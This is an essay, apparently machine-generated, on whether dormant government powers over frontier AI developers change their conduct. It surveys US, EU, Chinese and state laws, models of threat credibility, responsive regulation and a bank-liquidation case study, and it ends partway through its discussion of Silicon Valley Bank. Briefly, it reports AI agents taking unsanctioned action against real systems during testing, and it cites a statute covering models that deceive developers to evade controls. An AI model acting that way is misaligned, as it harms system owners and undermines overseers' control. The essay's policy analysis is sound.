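# Do unused emergency powers over frontier AI change what developers do?

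## What a dormant power is and who holds one over frontier AI

A dormant power is a legal authority that a government holds but is not using, whether or not it has used that authority before. Governments hold many such powers over private firms, such as the power to order food withdrawn from sale or to refuse a broadcaster a new licence. Since 2023, several governments have acquired, borrowed or proposed similar powers over the companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at least as capable as the best available.

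An unused power is hard to assess from outside. If firms obey because they fear it, officials have no reason to use it, so the public record contains no orders or court cases. The record looks the same if firms have concluded that officials will never use the power and officials have given up trying.

Invocation is the formal use of a power, such as an order to withdraw a product. A threat is a warning from an official to a firm, public or private, that the government will invoke the power unless the firm does something. The weight of a threat depends on its credibility, meaning how likely the firm thinks the government is to invoke the power if the firm does not comply. Atrophy is the loss of a power's influence while the power remains in law. Most powers have a trigger, the finding or event that the law requires before officials may act, so a government can be willing to invoke a power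 and still have no lawful way to do it.

### Halting, setting standards and compelling disclosure

A power to halt a deployment lets a government stop a developer from releasing a model or make it withdraw one. The United States may have such a power in section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which authorises the president to seize or shut down electronic devices in a national emergency. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) thought that "devices" might include computers and servers, but that the government was unlikely to use the provision on AI.

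Under a power to impose standards, the model stays on the market, but the developer must test or guard it in specified ways. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, for every model it classes as carrying systemic risk. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, regard this as the weakest requirement that still makes a developer show that anyone has tested its model. The developer may do the testing itself.

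A power to compel disclosure gives its holder only information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, reproduces the text in *California SB 53* (2025).

China's Interim Measures of August 2023 require a company whose generative AI service could sway public opinion to register the model with regulators and pass a security assessment before release (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

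### Who holds what in December 2026

Congress wrote none of the American federal powers with AI in mind. Bullock and colleagues concluded that existing law could not support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models. Two years later, in *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) examined the narrower idea of compulsory government review of models before release. They found no clear basis for such a review in the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for steering industry towards national defence. They also expected courts to reject the stretched readings of other emergency laws that the review would need.

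Three states have passed laws aimed specifically at the developers of frontier models. California was first, followed by New York with the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Only the Illinois act requires annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Another firm's briefing, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), treats the three laws together as a de facto national standard, because developers deploy the same models in those states as everywhere else.

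| Holder | Power | Kind | Position in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Defense Production Act: demand information, put government contracts first | Disclosure, mainly | On the books; President Trump rescinded the AI testing order in 2025 | Ball and Frazier |
| US federal government | Export controls on goods, software and data | Halt | Already in use by July 2024 | Bullock and colleagues |
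| US federal government | Emergency sanctions; seizure or shutdown of devices | Halt | On the books; weak legal footing for reviewing models | Ball and Frazier |
| European Commission | AI Act, Articles 91 to 93: demand documents, test models, restrict them, fine providers | All three | Enforceable since August 2026 | Schwab and colleagues |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Registration and security assessment before release | All three | In force since August 2023 | Zhang and colleagues |
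| California | SB 53 | Disclosure | In force since January 2026 | Zhang and colleagues |
| New York | RAISE Act | Disclosure | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | New York State Legislature |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Disclosure and audit | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Davis Wright Tremaine |

China's power is the least dormant of these because every covered service has to pass through it, but it mainly targets content and ordinary security. Zhang and colleagues found that China's mechanisms for preventing catastrophes were underdeveloped, and its emergency guidance for generative AI is not binding.

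Most other governments hold no dormant power over frontier AI. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Eleven have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation in the survey, six are in binding law, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit, but it has no statutory mandate and cannot make a company change a model. Developers therefore cannot be cooperating with the institute out of fear of its powers, though they might be doing so out of fear of future legislation.

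### The state disclosure laws

The California and New York laws share most of their wording. Both apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put the heavier duties on "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, unless it sets or agrees to another schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York.

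*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents this design as a response to a dilemma over evidence. A legislature that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, but one that waits for more evidence may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards and gives the state information to check them.

Neither California's law nor New York's lets officials stop a release because they think the model is dangerous. Fines reach $1 million in California. In New York they reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. New York also forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, but the penalty is $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year, on top of any other liability.

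The conditions that trigger a power matter as much as the penalty it carries. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts of AI agents that had taken unsanctioned action against real systems during testing. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack. The statute's definition of a critical safety incident suggests why. It covers death or bodily injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, meaning a risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around its controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody and does modest damage can fall outside all of these categories, so California's silence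 about the hack doesn't show that its officials were unwilling to act.

Governor Gavin Newsom responded in September by ordering state agencies to draw up new safety plans. According to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order revived parts of a tougher bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

The credibility of New York's powers over AI developers depends partly on staff. The state's oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Governor Kathy Hochul said that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". In November the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Credibility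 also depends on Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill from one Democratic and one Republican House member that would override state AI laws for three years. A developer that expects Congress to pass a similar bill has less reason to worry about regulators in New York or California.

### Deterrence, decay or hidden pressure

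Some people think that a power, or even the prospect of one, changes behavior without being used. The leading American labs already voluntarily let a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models. Ball and Frazier think the labs might agree to have that testing done two or three weeks before each release, because cooperating gives them their best chance of keeping a compulsory regime "off the table". But Ball and Frazier also believe that the president lacks authority to impose a mandatory review, so the labs would be heading off a power that does not yet exist. They also think the labs would want to avoid headlines that blame a wave of cyberattacks on a model that skipped federal testing, and this motive would produce the same cooperation.

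Sceptics expect an unused power to lose credibility over time. One of them, Anton Leicht, argues in Schwab and colleagues' summary that the EU's AI Act has faltered, with its implementation repeatedly delayed and enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. If he is right, each delay makes the power slightly less credible, until companies plan as though it did not exist.

A different worry is that unused powers do change what firms do, but without legal process or review. Officials can press a company to act without issuing a formal order, which Americans call jawboning. The company then has no order to appeal, and a court has nothing to review. Japan has no binding statute on general-purpose AI in the survey, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert's model case was the security screening of telecommunications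 suppliers, where the guidance did not name its target but everyone understood who it was. Schwab and colleagues call the result "administrative and commercial compulsion, rather than legal force". The voluntary testing that Ball and Frazier recommend might fit the same description, since the government would get by agreement something they doubt it could lawfully demand.

### Why silence is weak evidence

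Whether a power changed a firm's conduct depends on what the firm would have done without it, which nobody can observe directly. The California and New York legislatures both recorded in their statutes that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, two years before SB 53 became law, and Zhang and colleagues report that twelve companies had one by December 2025. A framework on a leading developer's website in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that SB 53 caused the developer to publish it.

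The law might still make a framework harder to abandon. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency partly by arguing that it holds developers to their safety commitments. But in February 2026, with SB 53 in force, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause model development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. SB 53 does not require a large developer to keep such a commitment, but if the developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days.

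Much of the relevant evidence is also private. By late January 2024, the Commerce Department had begun requiring AI companies to report safety test results, but Bullock and colleagues wrote that July that it had published no details of the requirement. Incident reports under the California and New York laws are exempt from public-records requests. Outsiders will get anonymised, aggregated information once a year, beginning in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York.

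Some firms want what the regulator wants. In spring 2026 Anthropic held back its model Mythos from general release because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave access to selected private organisations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. Ball and Frazier describe the decision as Anthropic's own. An observer who knew only that a company had a dangerous model, talked to the government and did not release it could easily conclude that a government threat had worked.

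Timing and comparisons between firms can be better evidence than silence. Timing helps if a firm changes course soon after a power or a threat appears and nothing else explains the change. Comparison helps if a power covers some firms and leaves out similar ones. For example, twenty companies promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and Zhang and colleagues report that eight had not done so. If the ones among those eight that are covered by state disclosure laws now publish, and the rest still do not, the laws probably made the difference. Comparing states that have these laws with states that do not will fail, because developers release the same models nationwide.

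Internal records are more direct evidence, because an email or a board minute can show whether managers were considering the power when they made a decision. But these records rarely become public except through litigation and official inquiries.

How firms behave after a threat is not carried out is also evidence. Suppose an official threatens a developer, the developer refuses, and the official does nothing. If other firms were complying because they feared the power would be used, they should become less compliant over the following months. If they comply as before, then either that fear was never their reason, or the pressure on them comes from something that one failed threat doesn't change, such as their government contracts.

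## When an unused threat works and when it stops working

A simple model shows what an unused power needs in order to change a firm's conduct. Suppose a government wants a developer to do something costly, such as delay a release for extra tests. Let c be the cost of complying, L the firm's loss if the government invokes the power, and q the chance the firm gives to invocation if it refuses. Refusing then costs the firm qL on average, and a firm that looks only at expected costs complies if

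c ≤ qL

If c is $40 million and L is $1 billion, the firm complies when it puts q at 4% or more, so a threat can work on a firm that thinks the government will probably do nothing. A government can also leave room for doubt without bluffing. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards*, a theoretical paper on cleaner technology, identifies circumstances in which a government does best to make regulation possible but not certain, and firms have reason to believe the threat.

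The cost c includes only measures the developer would not otherwise have taken. A developer that had already planned the tests has a c of zero and complies even if q is zero, so the power has not changed its behavior.

L includes lost customers and nervous investors as well as the penalty in the statute. Some of the loss can come before officials decide anything. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, makes this point about the open federal review of ABC's broadcast licences. If the firm has an exit option, meaning that it can escape the power by withdrawing its product or moving its business, L can't exceed the cost of leaving. If leaving would cost $60 million, q has to reach 67% before the firm will spend $40 million on complying.

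By this measure, the fines in the state disclosure laws justify very little spending on compliance, unless a developer also fears damage to its reputation or a loss of customers.

The government invokes the power only if the benefit, B, is greater than the drawbacks, K. B is the harm prevented, plus any extra compliance from other firms that are watching. K includes the service that users lose, the litigation and the political damage. The firm can't observe B or K, so its q is a guess at how likely B is to exceed K.

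### Why a harsher power can deter less

A legislature that wants more compliance might raise L, for instance by replacing a fine with a power to shut a model down. But a shutdown also hurts the firm's customers and gives the firm a strong reason to fight in court, so K rises too and q falls. If L rises tenfold while q falls to less than a tenth of its old value, the harsher power deters less.

Suppose B and K are both measured on a scale from 0 to 100, and the firm thinks every value of B is equally likely. A fine of $100 million has a K of 50, so the firm puts q at 50% and its expected loss at $50 million. A shutdown would cost the firm $1 billion but has a K of 97, so the firm puts q at 3% and its expected loss at only $30 million. A firm with a c of $40 million will therefore comply to avoid the fine but not to avoid the shutdown.

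### How unanswered breaches wear a threat down

Firms revise q, their estimate of the chance that the government will respond to a breach, as they watch what officials do. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the government is resolute. A resolute government responds to only half of breaches, because its evidence is sometimes weak or its staff are busy, and an irresolute one never responds. The firm's initial q is therefore half of 50%, or 25%.

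Now another firm breaches and the government does nothing. The firm revises its estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Out of 100 governments, 50 of them resolute, 25 of the resolute ones would act after a breach. The other 75 would do nothing, and 25 of those are resolute. The firm now puts the chance that its own government is resolute at one in three, and q falls to 16.7%. The firm repeats the calculation after each further unanswered breach.

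| Unanswered breaches so far | Chance that the government is resolute | q | Expected loss if L is $1 billion | Cost of complying for the next firm to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | $250 million | $300 million |
| 1 | 33.3% | 16.7% | $167 million | $200 million |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | $100 million | $120 million |
| 3 | 11.1% | 5.6% | $56 million | $60 million |
| 4 | 5.9% | 2.9% | $29 million | $40 million |

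The last column shows why a firm breaches while the threat is still strong. Five firms decide one after another. The first breaches because complying would cost it $300 million, more than its expected loss of $250 million from breaching. Each of the other four would have complied at the start, but by its turn, earlier unanswered breaches have made breaching cheaper than complying. The fifth firm, with a c of $40 million, would still have complied after three unanswered breaches, but the fourth breach lowers q below the 4% needed to deter it, so it breaches too.

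If the government had responded to the first breach, it would have shown that it was resolute. The firms' estimate of q would have jumped to 50% and their expected loss to $500 million, enough to make all five comply from then on.

A government with a reputation for strictness loses it faster when breaches go unanswered. If resolute governments answered nine breaches in ten, q would start at 45% and drop to 8.2% after one unanswered breach and to 0.9% after two.

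If there are no breaches, q stays at 25% however long the power goes unused, because resolute and irresolute governments behave identically when they have nothing to respond to. Disuse is therefore evidence of weakness only if officials knew about a breach, could lawfully have acted, and did not. California's silence about the OpenAI hack does not meet these conditions, though developers may still have learned from the episode that SB 53 covers less than they had supposed.

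*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) works out a similar logic for a monopolist that faces a possible rival in each of a series of markets. If a rival enters, the monopolist can either give way or fight a price war, which would cost it more. In the last market it has no later rivals to impress, so it gives way. The rival in the second-last market foresees this and enters, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier market, back to the first. Reinhard Selten called this the chain-store paradox, because one would expect the monopolist to fight early rivals to frighten off later ones.

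Kreps and Wilson resolved the paradox by assuming that rivals see a small chance that the monopolist likes price wars. Suppose rivals would gain as much from unopposed entry as they would lose in a price war. If they put that chance at even one in a thousand, they stay out as long as more than ten markets remain, because they know that even a monopolist that dislikes price wars would fight to protect its reputation.

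The model gives the same lesson about disuse if the monopolist stands for a regulator and entry stands for a breach. When no rival enters, beliefs about the monopolist do not change. Fighting an entrant maintains or improves its reputation, but if it gives way once, later rivals treat it as weak for good. One lapse is enough because, in the model, a monopolist that likes fighting always fights, whereas the resolute government in the table lets half of all breaches pass.

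Their model also suggests that using the power once may not show that a government is willing to keep using it. A weak monopolist fights early entrants to deter later ones, so an irresolute government with many cases ahead might make an example of the first offender. It would have less reason to do so near the end of its term, when it has few later cases to influence.

Kreps and Wilson credit the economist Paul Milgrom with observing that a reputation can survive even when every rival knows the monopolist is weak, as long as they are unsure whether the others know. Private doubts about a regulator may therefore do little damage, while an open failure does much more because each firm knows the others have seen it.

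In a second model in the same paper, a single rival meets the monopolist repeatedly and has its own reputation for toughness to protect. Both sides may then keep fighting at a loss, each hoping the other will give in first. Frontier AI is closer to this case, since a few developers deal repeatedly with the same officials. A developer may refuse a demand it could easily meet because it expects more demands if it agrees.

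### The ladder of sanctions

One remedy for a threat too drastic to use is to add milder ones below it. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the best-known version in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They drew the regulator's penalties as a pyramid, with the mildest at the base, because most enforcement should happen there. As *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes the scheme, officials always begin with persuasion and appeals to social responsibility, and keep coercion as the last resort. They become tougher with a firm that resists and ease off when it cooperates.

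Ayres and Braithwaite called a regulator with a severe power in reserve a "benign big gun". Braithwaite had argued in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that regulators can speak more softly when they carry big sticks, but that it is crucial for them to have "a hierarchy of lesser sanctions" as well.

In the earlier example, adding lower rungs raises the firm's expected loss. The $100 million fine alone gave an expected loss of $50 million, and the shutdown alone gave $30 million. Suppose instead that officials impose the fine first and consider a shutdown only if the firm still refuses. They can then tell a court that they tried something milder, so the K of a shutdown falls from 97 to, say, 90, and its q rises from 3% to 10%. A firm that plans to hold out faces a 50% chance of the fine and, if fined, a 10% chance of losing another $1 billion. Its expected loss is 0.5 × ($100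 million + 0.1 × $1 billion), or $100 million. The ladder also gives officials penalties for small breaches that are easier to impose, so fewer breaches go unanswered and q decays more slowly.

Mild penalties can have a large effect if they change how officials treat a firm afterwards. Innes and Sam (2008) recount the economist Winston Harrington's 1988 explanation of why many firms complied with American environmental rules even though regulators rarely imposed fines and kept them low. Harrington argued that regulators concentrated on "bad" firms. A "good" firm that broke the rules risked joining that group and facing years of closer attention, which would hurt it much more than the fine.

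A severe last resort can also do harm. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* cites research by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues, who found that nonviolent resistance to regimes is twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, and that a violent wing makes a nonviolent movement less effective. The article argues that this refutes the "benign big gun" as a general theory of social action. Shutting down a company's product is very different from armed struggle, so the finding is weak evidence about firms, but it does undercut the assumption that a more frightening last resort always makes persuasion easier.

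### Atrophy without a breach

A power can lose its influence even if every firm has always obeyed, for example when K rises because the public comes to depend on a firm. Suppose that when few people used a developer's model, the K of a shutdown was 80, and the firm put q at 20% and its expected loss at $200 million. Once hospitals and government agencies run on the model, K reaches 97, q drops to 3% and the expected loss falls to $30 million. The firm, whose c is $40 million, stops complying, even though the law has not changed and officials have not backed down from anything. Governments had the same problem with large banks, whose closure would have hurt depositors and other banks.

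Courts can also narrow a power, as they did with American emergency standards for workplaces. A ruling may require stronger evidence before officials act, which lowers q. It may also lead firms to expect that a judge will suspend any order while they appeal, which lowers L because they can keep selling in the meantime. A defeat for one agency can weaken powers that it never tried to use, if those powers rest on similar wording.

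The third way is administrative. Officials who know how to run an investigation retire, nobody updates the procedures, and the budget goes elsewhere. The government would then have to hire people and write rules before using the power, which adds to K and might take too long in a fast-moving emergency. New York's new office for AI oversight is still building the capacity that older agencies can lose.

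Firms may be slow to notice changes in officials' ability to use a power. A power that officials can no longer use in practice will still deter firms that think they can. Firms can also dismiss a power that officials have carefully prepared to use, and then it doesn't deter them. Companies that employ former officials are probably the least likely to make these mistakes.

### Threats of legislation and threats without law

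Governments also threaten firms with powers they do not yet have. Segerson and Miceli (1998) modelled this for pollution in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. As Segerson and Wu (2006) describe the model, a regulator bargains with a single firm, or a representative of its industry, over how much to cut emissions. If the talks fail, the legislature may impose a law. The same compliance condition applies, with the law in place of the order. A firm that expects the law to cost it $100 million, and puts the chance of it passing at 30%, will accept any voluntary deal costing up to $30 million.

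The government may prefer the deal too. Segerson and Miceli (1997) note in their working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, that voluntary agreements can give firms more flexibility and reduce administrative costs. The deal on pre-release testing that Ball and Frazier think the labs might accept would be an agreement of this kind.

But firms can lower q, the chance of a law, by lobbying. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models that chance as the result of a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby. Suppose the firm in the last example could cut the chance of a law from 30% to 10% by spending $5 million on lobbying. Its total expected loss would be $15 million, made up of the lobbying and an expected $10 million from the law, so it would reject any voluntary deal that cost more. The paper still concludes that an agreement emerges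 that improves welfare and is more efficient than the threatened pollution quota, so lobbying does not make such threats useless. AI developers could, for example, lower q by backing a federal bill that overrides state laws.

A threat against a whole industry also creates a free-rider problem. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018), a later review, discusses this problem. Imagine ten firms that would each lose $100 million from a new law. If one firm's voluntary effort makes the law 3 percentage points less likely, the effort is worth $30 million to the industry but only $3 million to that firm, so each firm would rather let the others make the effort.

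Political scientists call this kind of pressure the shadow of hierarchy. Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert (2008) treated the credibility of the threatened legislation as the main condition for an industry to regulate itself. Meyer describes an exception in intermodal transport, which means moving freight by a combination of ship, rail and road. The European Commission's threat to legislate was highly credible, and EU institutions had a fairly high degree of control over the private process, yet self-regulation failed. The compliance condition allows for such failures. Even if q is 100%, a firm refuses when c is greater than L, and no single firm can deliver something that requires all its competitors to agree.

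Some agencies threaten firms without the enforceable power to back up their threats. In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) defends this practice in rapidly changing industries, where the facts are unclear and a formal rule might soon be wrong. Wu thinks such informality is much harder to justify in settled industries. Frontier AI is changing rapidly, so the argument would favour giving its regulators some latitude to make such threats.

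Brito (2014) objects to policymaking through "completely unenforceable threats", and points out that agencies often choose informal methods to avoid executive review and other checks. The model helps explain why a firm might obey anyway, since L can come from something other than the power the official mentions. For example, the firm may fear losing a contract with the same government, or that government's approval for its next merger.

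Walters (2026) argues that modern communications technology has made public statements a more powerful way for agencies to pursue policy, and that the law does little to restrain this. According to Walters, the last two presidential administrations used such statements aggressively for goals that may have exceeded their agencies' legal powers. If that is right, a firm's response to official pressure may be weak evidence of whether it fears the statutory power.

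### Surveillance and explicit threats

Officials can respond only to breaches they know about, so q is the chance that they detect a breach multiplied by the chance that they act once they have detected it. The firm with a c of $40 million needs a q of 4%, which could come from a 40% chance of detection and a 10% chance of action, or the reverse. The chance of detection is often easier to raise than the chance of action, because an inspection is far less disruptive than a shutdown. But if officials detect more breaches and other firms see them do nothing, the officials lose credibility faster.

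Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested when firms keep their promises to regulate themselves. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, including some that had committed to policing their own compliance. They examined whether the link between these commitments and better compliance depended on how closely regulators watched a facility, whether it had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions, and its past record.

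Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments to self-regulate when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to do so. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence.

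*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a companion study by Toffel and Short, found that facilities that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, on average. The evidence was strong for facilities with clean records, but the study found none for those with more problematic histories. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of self-policing facilities, which could weaken those commitments if scrutiny helps make firms keep their word.

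Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, sums up the 2010 results by crediting regulators' "watchful eyes more than their shaking fists". The results do favour surveillance over explicit threats, but Short and Toffel measured only whether firms kept a promise. A threat might still get a reluctant firm to make one. Regulators may also have threatened the facilities they trusted least, in which case some of the poor follow-through would have happened without any threat. The study was observational, so it cannot fully separate the effect of threats from regulators' choice of whom to threaten.

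The study also does not show that surveillance works without sanctions. Every facility in it was subject to a law that regulators actively enforced, and a manager who expects an inspection has reason to fear the consequences of a bad one. Ruvinsky also quotes James Salzman, who says that plenty of data link "big sticks" to better compliance. The study is therefore better evidence about how to use a working enforcement system than about a power that officials have never invoked.

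Short suggests in the same article that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs". Outsiders can observe less at an AI company because many of the important events happen on private servers. Even state regulators depend mainly on what developers report.

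## The power to wind up failing banks

Banking provides the best measurement of what a dormant power does, because in July 2010 the US Congress brought some companies under a takeover power and left similar ones much as they were. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, had long been able to take over a failed bank, but not the bank's parent company or the parent's other businesses, such as securities trading. When such companies were collapsing in 2008, officials could either rescue them or let them go through ordinary bankruptcy, as Lehman Brothers did. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act gave officials a third option, the Orderly Liquidation Authority.

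### Whom the authority covers and what they lose

The authority covers any financial company whose failure would endanger the financial system, except an insured bank, which stays under the FDIC's older rules. There is no list of such companies. According to the FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024), officials would decide whether a company qualifies only as it approached failure. The FDIC has concentrated its planning on the eight American banking groups that regulators class as globally systemically important.

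To invoke the power, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board must recommend it, and the Treasury secretary then decides after consulting the president. (For securities brokers and insurers, another federal body takes the FDIC's place.) The U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* requires the secretary to find that the company is in default or close to it, that ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability, and that no private solution is available. If the company's directors object, a federal court has 24 hours to review the decision, and it may consider only whether the company is near default and whether it counts as a financial company. Long litigation, which makes many drastic powers hard to use, is therefore a small obstacle here.

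The statute makes shareholders and creditors bear the losses. Managers responsible for the failure lose their jobs, and the FDIC can try to recover their pay. The FDIC expects to liquidate only the parent company. The subsidiaries, including the bank, would move to a temporary company and stay open, while the parent's shares and unsecured debts would stay behind to absorb the losses. The Treasury can lend the temporary company cash. If the proceeds of the liquidation don't cover the loan, other financial companies must repay the rest.

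Nobody has ever used the authority. In April 2024 the FDIC's chairman, Martin Gruenberg, acknowledged that the agency had not yet wound up any of the eight groups this way. Until it did, he said, "there will be questions as to whether it can be done" (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026) still described the authority as untested in June 2026.

### What banks did after July 2010

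The power to wind up failing banks changes what a bank's owners, managers and lenders can expect if the bank fails, without ordering the bank to do anything while it is healthy. They have more reason to be careful if they expect liquidation than if they expect a rescue, which would let them take large risks and leave part of the cost to the government. Being careful means giving up the extra profit from risky business.

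*Resolution threats and bank discipline* (Ignatowski and Korte, 2014) tests whether banks became more careful after the new law. It compares the banking groups that the law affected most with groups for which it changed little. The first set had a large share of their assets in businesses that the FDIC previously could not have taken over, while the second set's subsidiaries were mainly insured banks. If both sets faced the same economy and the same other regulations, any extra fall in risk in the first set would be the effect of the FDIC's new authority.

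Their main measure of risk was the z-score, which estimates how far a bank is from failure. In its usual form,

z = (average return on assets + equity as a share of assets) ÷ standard deviation of returns

A bank's z-score is the number of standard deviations its returns would have to fall below average to wipe out its equity, so a higher score means a safer bank. A bank with an average return of 1%, equity of 9% and a standard deviation of 0.5% has a z-score of 20.

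Ignatowski and Korte compared the eight quarters before the reform with the eight quarters after it. The z-scores of the newly exposed banks rose by more than 7% on average, while those of the comparison group hardly changed. In the example, a 7% rise would take the score from 20 to 21.4. The bank could achieve this noticeable increase in caution without transforming its business, by raising its equity from 9% to 9.7% of its assets.

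The share prices of the newly exposed groups also became less volatile, which suggests that investors thought they were safer too, and the banks shifted their new lending towards less risky loans. The loan data are valuable because choosing new borrowers is closer to a decision about risk than raising the z-score is. A bank can raise its z-score simply by holding more equity, which regulators were pressing banks to do anyway.

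The largest and most systemically important institutions showed no such effect. Ignatowski and Korte think the threat to liquidate these institutions was not credible. Liquidating a very large bank could disrupt lending and markets even with a Treasury credit line in place, so officials would be tempted to rescue it. If they are right, the authority failed to restrain the companies whose collapse was the main reason for creating it.

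### Did size make the threat less credible?

The finding for the largest banks has other possible explanations. There are so few of these banks that a study could easily miss a 7% effect among them. The largest banks also had an unusual crisis. In 2008 and 2009 the government agreed to guarantee part of $306 billion of Citigroup's assets and offered similar cover for $118 billion at Bank of America, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). Losses left over from the crisis could have kept such banks' z-scores low for years, even if their managers had become more cautious.

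The effect on the other banks is also open to doubt. Prieto (2013), an economist at Germany's central bank, discussed a draft of *Wishful Thinking or Effective Threat?* and pointed out that the Dodd-Frank Act changed much else at the same time. It restricted banks' trading on their own account (the Volcker Rule) and changed their capital requirements. Groups with large businesses outside their insured banks were probably more exposed to several of these changes, so they might have cut risk even without the Orderly Liquidation Authority.

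If trading limits and capital rules had caused the fall in risk, one would expect risk to have fallen at the largest banks too, since they traded the most and drew the most attention from regulators. No such fall appeared there, which makes these rules a less convincing explanation for the fall at other banks, unless something particular to the largest banks hid the effect.

Prieto's point about smaller groups is harder to answer. The authority applies only if a company's failure would threaten the whole financial system. A small banking group would go through ordinary bankruptcy, as it would have before 2010, so it had little reason to react to the new law. If the paper's interpretation is right, the response should have come mainly from mid-sized groups, large enough for officials to consider using the authority but small enough for them to actually use it. If small groups responded just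 as strongly, something else was probably making them more careful.

The timing also made other explanations possible. The draft compared mid-2007 to mid-2009 with mid-2010 to mid-2012 and left out the year between. Any shock in that year that hit the two groups differently would look like an effect of the law. House prices had collapsed in Nevada, Arizona and Florida while holding up in much of the country, so a bank's location alone could have changed its lending. Prieto also noted that a bank's past risk-taking might affect which group it fell into. He nonetheless called the work careful and thought the open problems were fixable.

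The study is therefore reasonable evidence that an unused power can make some firms more cautious. It is weaker evidence about why the largest firms did not respond, because it measured their risk, not their beliefs. The bank failures of March 2023 gave more direct evidence of what officials would do.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had about $200 billion in assets and ranked eighteenth among American banking groups. More than 90% of its deposits were above the FDIC's insurance limit of $250,000, and over 40% of its assets were long-dated securities that had lost value as interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it needed to raise money to cover losses, and depositors rushed to withdraw. California closed the bank and appointed the FDIC to take it over. By the evening of 12 March, federal officials had promised to protect every depositor there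 and at Signature Bank, which had also failed.

They did this with the "systemic risk exception", which lets the FDIC depart from its duty to choose the cheapest way to deal with a failed bank. The FDIC expects the guarantee to cost $16.7 billion, and it charged 110 other banks to recover the money. The Federal Reserve also set up an emergency lending programme for the rest of the banking system.

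The American case is a poor test of the Orderly Liquidation Authority, though Zhang regards the episode as evidence that regulators were too frightened to use the tools Dodd-Frank had given them. The statute excludes insured banks, so regulators could have used the authority only on Silicon Valley Bank's parent company, while the run was on the bank itself. The FDIC says in its guidance that regional groups, which keep almost all their business in one insured bank, are generally better suited to the older procedure.

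Officials followed part of the plan that Silicon Valley Bank had given the FDIC in 2022 for its own failure. One option in the plan was to sell the whole bank, and the FDIC took the bank over, ran it through a temporary bank and sold it to First Citizens. But large depositors, who would normally have been exposed to losses, had none.

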